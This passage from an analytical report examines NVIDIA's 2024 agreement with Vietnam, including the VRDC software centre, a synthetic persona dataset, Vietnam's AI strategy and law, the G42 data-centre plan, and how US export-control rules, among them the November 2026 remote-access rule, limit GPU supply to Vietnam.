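The proposals suggest that the AI data centre had not become a definite project by August 2026. NVIDIA advised Vietnam to draw up a plan, and the account mentions neither the data centre nor the 2024 agreement. A discussion of national computing capacity would probably have mentioned the data centre if it had been under construction.

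A change of ministries could be part of the explanation. The planning ministry handled the 2024 agreement and has since become part of the finance ministry, while the new talks were with the science ministry. Quan's officials may have been working on a separate agenda. The proposals suggest that NVIDIA expects Vietnam to lead on infrastructure, though they don't cancel the earlier agreement. Thanh Niên's *NVIDIA và bài toán năng lực AI quốc gia* (2026), a sponsored article, similarly describes the company as a supplier of technology.

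### 900,000 invented personas

On 5 June 2026, FPT and NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Vietnam, a dataset of personas, or descriptions of invented people. It is for developers who want AI systems to reflect Vietnam's language, culture and working life. They can use the personas to create training examples or to test a system with different kinds of users, for example by checking whether a chatbot gives useful answers to both a rice farmer in the Mekong Delta and an office worker in Hanoi.

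Vietnam Tribune's *FPT and NVIDIA collaborate to release the Nemotron-Personas-Vietnam datasets* (2026), a press release, reports a total of 900,000 synthetic personas based on official statistics and Vietnam's geography. Each record has 31 fields: nine personas, six attributes of those personas, 15 pieces of background information and an identifier. The dataset may therefore describe only 100,000 invented people, each in nine ways, though the press release does not make this clear.

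NVIDIA contributed the method and its software for generating synthetic data. FPT Smart Cloud supplied the computing power, an FPT research institute led the technical work and checked the results, and another FPT unit collected survey data. The release does not credit the VRDC with any of this work, so the dataset is not evidence of the centre's output.

The dataset is free to download and open to commercial use. Anyone can inspect it, so it is easier to verify than most of what NVIDIA has announced in Vietnam. Its usefulness is less certain, because the press release reports no test of whether it improves a model. Official statistics can help give a dataset the right proportion of farmers or students, but they cannot guarantee realistic descriptions of those people.

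### Training and start-ups

In September 2025, NVIDIA reported that more than 21,000 people in Vietnam had enrolled in its Deep Learning Institute and that over 61,000 developers there were using its platform. Inception, its start-up programme, had more than 180 Vietnamese members, up from just over 100 at the time of the signing.

These counts come from NVIDIA and measure participation. The company did not report how many students finished a course, how many had enrolled before the agreement, or whether the start-ups had grown with its help. Even less information is available about the scholarships planned in 2024. In September 2025, Dung asked NVIDIA to expand an "AI Academy" scholarship programme for local engineers, which suggests that the programme already existed, but Hai Yen does not report how many people had received a scholarship.

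## How does the deal serve Vietnam's aim of becoming an AI hub, and what limits it?

Vietnam set AI targets almost four years before the 2024 agreement, in a national strategy that the prime minister approved in January 2021. The strategy aims to place the country among the top four in AI in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and the top 50 in the world by 2030. Its other targets for 2030 are three national centres for data storage and high-performance computing, and ten AI brands with a regional reputation.

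The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, went further in Resolution 57, issued 17 days after the signing in Hanoi. By 2030, it wants Vietnam to be among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and development, and it wants research and development spending to reach 2% of GDP, with most of the money coming from outside the state budget. It also wants at least three more of the world's leading technology organisations to set up headquarters, research or production in Vietnam, and the VRDC is the kind of investment it had in mind.

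The National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law provides for a national AI development fund and for national AI infrastructure, in which private investors have a role. Foreign companies that supply high-risk AI systems in Vietnam must have a legal contact point there. This requirement matters more to companies that sell AI services to Vietnamese users than to the VRDC, which mostly writes software for NVIDIA's worldwide business.

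### What the deal adds

An AI hub needs engineers, computing power, capital and models that work well in the local language. The deal helps most with engineers. The VRDC lets them work on products for a world market without emigrating, and some will probably later start companies or teach. The rest of the economy gains less if they stay at NVIDIA and their work goes to its other offices.

The purchase of VinBrain may have kept a skilled team together in Vietnam, but it also put a Vietnamese company with its own medical product under American ownership. Vietnam therefore has one fewer candidate for the AI brands it counts under its 2021 strategy.

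The promised AI data centre would add computing power and could count as one of the strategy's three national centres. Until it is built, the deal helps with computing power mainly by giving Vietnam a closer relationship with NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

The deal has brought little visible capital investment. Neither side attached a sum to the agreement, and a software centre spends most of its money on salaries. The published terms do not include a local AI model, and NVIDIA did not offer to help with one until August 2026.

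### Partners and projects beyond NVIDIA

Vietnam's AI plans also involve partners other than NVIDIA. On 9 February 2026, FPT and the Viet Thai Group, the company behind the Highlands Coffee chain, signed a framework agreement with G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. They plan to install AI and cloud computing capacity for government and business users at three data-centre locations in Vietnam. In its press release, G42 (2026) linked the project to Vietnam's ambition to become "a leading AI hub in Southeast Asia".

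The partners have "consumption commitments of up to $1 billion", which are promises to buy at most that amount of computing services. Such promises can help a developer borrow, because lenders like to see customers in advance, but they are not a construction budget. G42 did not identify the buyers. The partners still had to divide the work between public and private users, obtain regulatory approval and start developing the sites.

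This was another signed plan, but it was more specific than the 2024 agreement because it named partners and specified the number of sites and a sum of money. The release does not mention NVIDIA or any other chip supplier. According to the release, FPT's existing AI factories in Japan and Vietnam ranked 36th and 38th on the June 2025 Top 500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

Vietnam is also trying to develop its own chips. In June 2026 the science ministry launched the Vietnam National Multi-Project Wafer Coordination Centre in Hanoi to support pilot production, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *National semiconductor centre launched to boost chip research* (2026). On a multi-project wafer, several designers share one disc of silicon and split the cost, so a university or start-up can test a design without paying for a whole production run. The centre's name suggests that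 it arranges these runs and does not manufacture the chips itself.

The government is preparing to help with sales too. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam turns to specialised chips for its semiconductor industry* (2026) describes a planned list of about 20 groups of specialised chips that would get priority in state purchasing. Viettel has designed a security chip to requirements set by a unit of the Government Cipher Committee, according to Vietnam News' *Việt Nam’s first homegrown security chip unveiled* (2026). These projects could build design skills, but a security chip cannot replace a GPU in an AI data centre. Vietnam still needs foreign chips for those data centres, and the best ones are subject to US export law.

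### How a US licence reaches a data centre in Vietnam

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. For a data centre in Vietnam, the process works roughly as follows:

1. **The chip.** BIS sorts products into control categories. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs, including the H100 and H200 in FPT's factory, fall into a category for advanced computing chips, and a related category covers the servers that contain them. The controls also apply when a company ships the hardware from a third country or passes it to another user inside Vietnam.
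2. **The destination.** BIS places countries in groups. D:1 is for national security concerns and D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, and Vietnam has been in both. D:1 is the one that matters for GPUs, because exporters need a licence to send advanced computing chips to countries in that group. BIS exempts some close partners from this requirement, but Vietnam is not one of them.
3. **The buyer.** A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5) needs a licence wherever its data centre is. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese-owned site in Vietnam would therefore need a licence even if Vietnam left D:1.
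4. **The review.** The exporter applies, and BIS decides. Under the general standard in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation as it stood in June 2026, officials judge each case on whether the export could strengthen a country's military enough to upset the balance in its region.

BIS has required licences for chip exports to D:1 countries, including Vietnam, since November 2023, but chips can still be shipped if it grants one. FPT's Vietnamese factory was on the June 2025 supercomputer list, so most of its chips must have arrived by that spring, probably with BIS's approval. The requirement still adds time and uncertainty for a company that has to commit to land, electricity and loans before it knows whether its chips will arrive.

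For about 18 months, it was unclear how far the US licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to Vietnam still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. In that text, the requirement specific to D:1 countries, the export-control group that includes Vietnam, covered only a less powerful class of chips.

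CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that BIS had stopped enforcing the controls based on destination, provided that no company from a D:5 country or Macau was involved. A Vietnamese company may therefore have been able to buy top GPUs without a licence in this period, though exporters could not be sure.

### Trump's promise to To Lam

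On 20 February 2026, Vietnam's top leader, To Lam, met President Donald Trump at the White House. According to the Vietnamese government, Trump told him that he would "instruct the relevant agencies" to remove Vietnam from the restricted list (The Star, *Trump to remove Vietnam from restricted tech list, says Hanoi*, 2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026) describes a weaker promise, in which Trump indicated that he would tell agencies to *consider* removal. The council, which represents American companies in the region, expected the technical reviews, clearance by several agencies and formal rule change to take many months.

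Six months later, Vietnam was still on D:1 and D:3. VietNamNet's *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam* (2026) reported on 29 August that Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Van Thang had called on the United States to remove it soon. During his visit to Washington on 27 and 28 August, Thang met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, among other officials. Vietnam News' *Deputy PM meets with senior US officials* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI and digital infrastructure. That agreement doesn't change the regulations.

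The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) official country table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still listed Vietnam in Group D in late August. The summary of BIS's next major chip rule, in November, does not mention a change for Vietnam. Vietnam was therefore probably still in D:1 when that rule took effect, but this is not confirmed.

The Business Council's point that licences bring delays, legal costs and uncertainty is more convincing than its broader claim that the two listings "prevent access to leading-edge AI accelerators" and confine Vietnam to low-value work such as assembly and testing. The broader claim is too strong because FPT has H100 and H200 GPUs, and American chip-design companies including Synopsys, Marvell and Qualcomm have engineering or research centres in Vietnam, according to Vietnam News' *Việt Nam – one of most attractive destinations for leading US semiconductor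 companies* (2026). The council's members also stand to gain from looser controls.

### The November 2026 rule

The licensing question became clearer, and probably worse for Vietnam, on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced new controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 (missile technology) and D:5. If Vietnam is still in D:1, its data centres again need a licence for advanced GPUs.

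BIS also added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to unauthorised users. None of the five was in Group D in August. Vietnam's absence from the new list does not indicate special trust, because the D:1 requirement would already cover it.

In the five added countries, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips without a licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that this will give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. BIS and Morrison Foerster describe the exemption as applying to the five added countries, and neither extends it to D:1. An American-owned data centre in Vietnam would therefore apparently need a licence, just like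 a Vietnamese-owned one. NVIDIA would apparently need one too for any large GPU system it wanted to install at the VRDC.

That could put Vietnam at a disadvantage, because an American cloud company choosing between Bangkok and Ho Chi Minh City now has a regulatory reason to prefer Bangkok. Leaving D:1 would remove Vietnam's current disadvantage, but it would not guarantee licence-free chips, because BIS can add more countries to the group of five.

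The rule also covers computing power that customers use over the internet. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre in any country will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, including China. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, fewer than the 1,000 GPUs that Viettel proposed in 2023.

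One large Chinese customer could therefore put a Vietnamese operator over the threshold. Operators that were already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue the service, though BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS also warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Vietnam exports heavily to the United States and wants better treatment under the export controls, so it has a strong reason to watch who rents its GPUs.

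Vietnamese companies can still rent computing power abroad. Before November, BIS did not treat remote use of a computer as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new restriction applies to customers from D:5 countries and Macau, which does not include Vietnam's. VRDC engineers and Hanoi start-ups can therefore use GPUs in the United States or Japan. The D:1 requirement mainly limits what Vietnam can build at home, which matters most for sovereign AI.

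### Why did NVIDIA's shipment halt leave out Vietnam?

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with NVIDIA's chips, told buyers about the halt, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

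The most likely explanation for Vietnam's omission is that the four countries had just become subject to a new requirement, while exporters had long assumed that shipments to Vietnam might need a licence. Vietnam may also have had few large orders waiting. Its absence from the list does not show that servers were reaching Vietnam freely.

Dân trí's *Lệnh kiểm soát chip AI của Mỹ* (2026) warned that the rule could delay data-centre projects across Southeast Asia, disrupt equipment supplies and make it harder to raise money. Investors may not distinguish sharply between neighbouring countries, and a lender that has just seen deliveries to Malaysia stop will probably scrutinise a project in Vietnam more closely.

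### Skills, dependence and electricity

The optimistic case is that NVIDIA brings skills and makes Vietnam more credible to other investors. FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, made a similar argument when he signed the agreement with G42, saying that Vietnam "cannot move forward alone" in AI and semiconductors and needs partners it can trust. Binh's company profits from such partnerships, but his point about skills is sound because few Vietnamese employers could offer engineers the range of work that NVIDIA advertises.

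The effect on other investors is harder to show. Intel had one of its largest assembly and testing plants in Vietnam long before the VRDC existed, so NVIDIA joined an industry that was already growing. G42 came later but did not cite NVIDIA's presence as a reason.

Vietnam News' *US semiconductor push offers Việt Nam opportunities, policy challenges* (2026), a commentary on the wider chip partnership between the US and Vietnam, is more sceptical. It describes the partnership as a long-term test of Vietnam's ability to reform its institutions and carry out its plans. It recommends putting quality and execution ahead of the number of projects if domestic capacity cannot keep up. This advice suits the AI data centre well, because Vietnam has plenty of agreements and would gain more from a site with a budget and a power connection than from another agreement.

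Dependence on NVIDIA is a risk, but partly Vietnam's choice. Tens of thousands of Vietnamese developers already use the company's platform, and NVIDIA's August 2026 proposals would add a national training programme and a language model built with its tools. Each step makes it more expensive to switch. Vietnam could reduce this risk by also teaching developers to use other companies' tools and by requiring publicly funded models to run on more than one type of chip. But buying from another American chip company would still require a US licence.

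A shortage of experienced engineers is another likely limit. A university can train a programmer in four years, but someone who can lead a chip or AI team needs much longer. The VRDC competes for these people with FPT, Viettel and the American design centres. NVIDIA's hiring could leave Vietnamese companies with fewer senior staff in the short term, even if working at NVIDIA helps more engineers reach that level over a decade.

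Electricity shortages could delay the data centre even if BIS approved every chip. The 100-megawatt site that Huang recommended to Viettel would use up to about 880 million kilowatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.3% of Vietnam's current electricity production. Vietnam can supply that much, but the site would need it in one place, day and night. In mid-2023, northern Vietnam had weeks of power cuts that forced factories to stop work.
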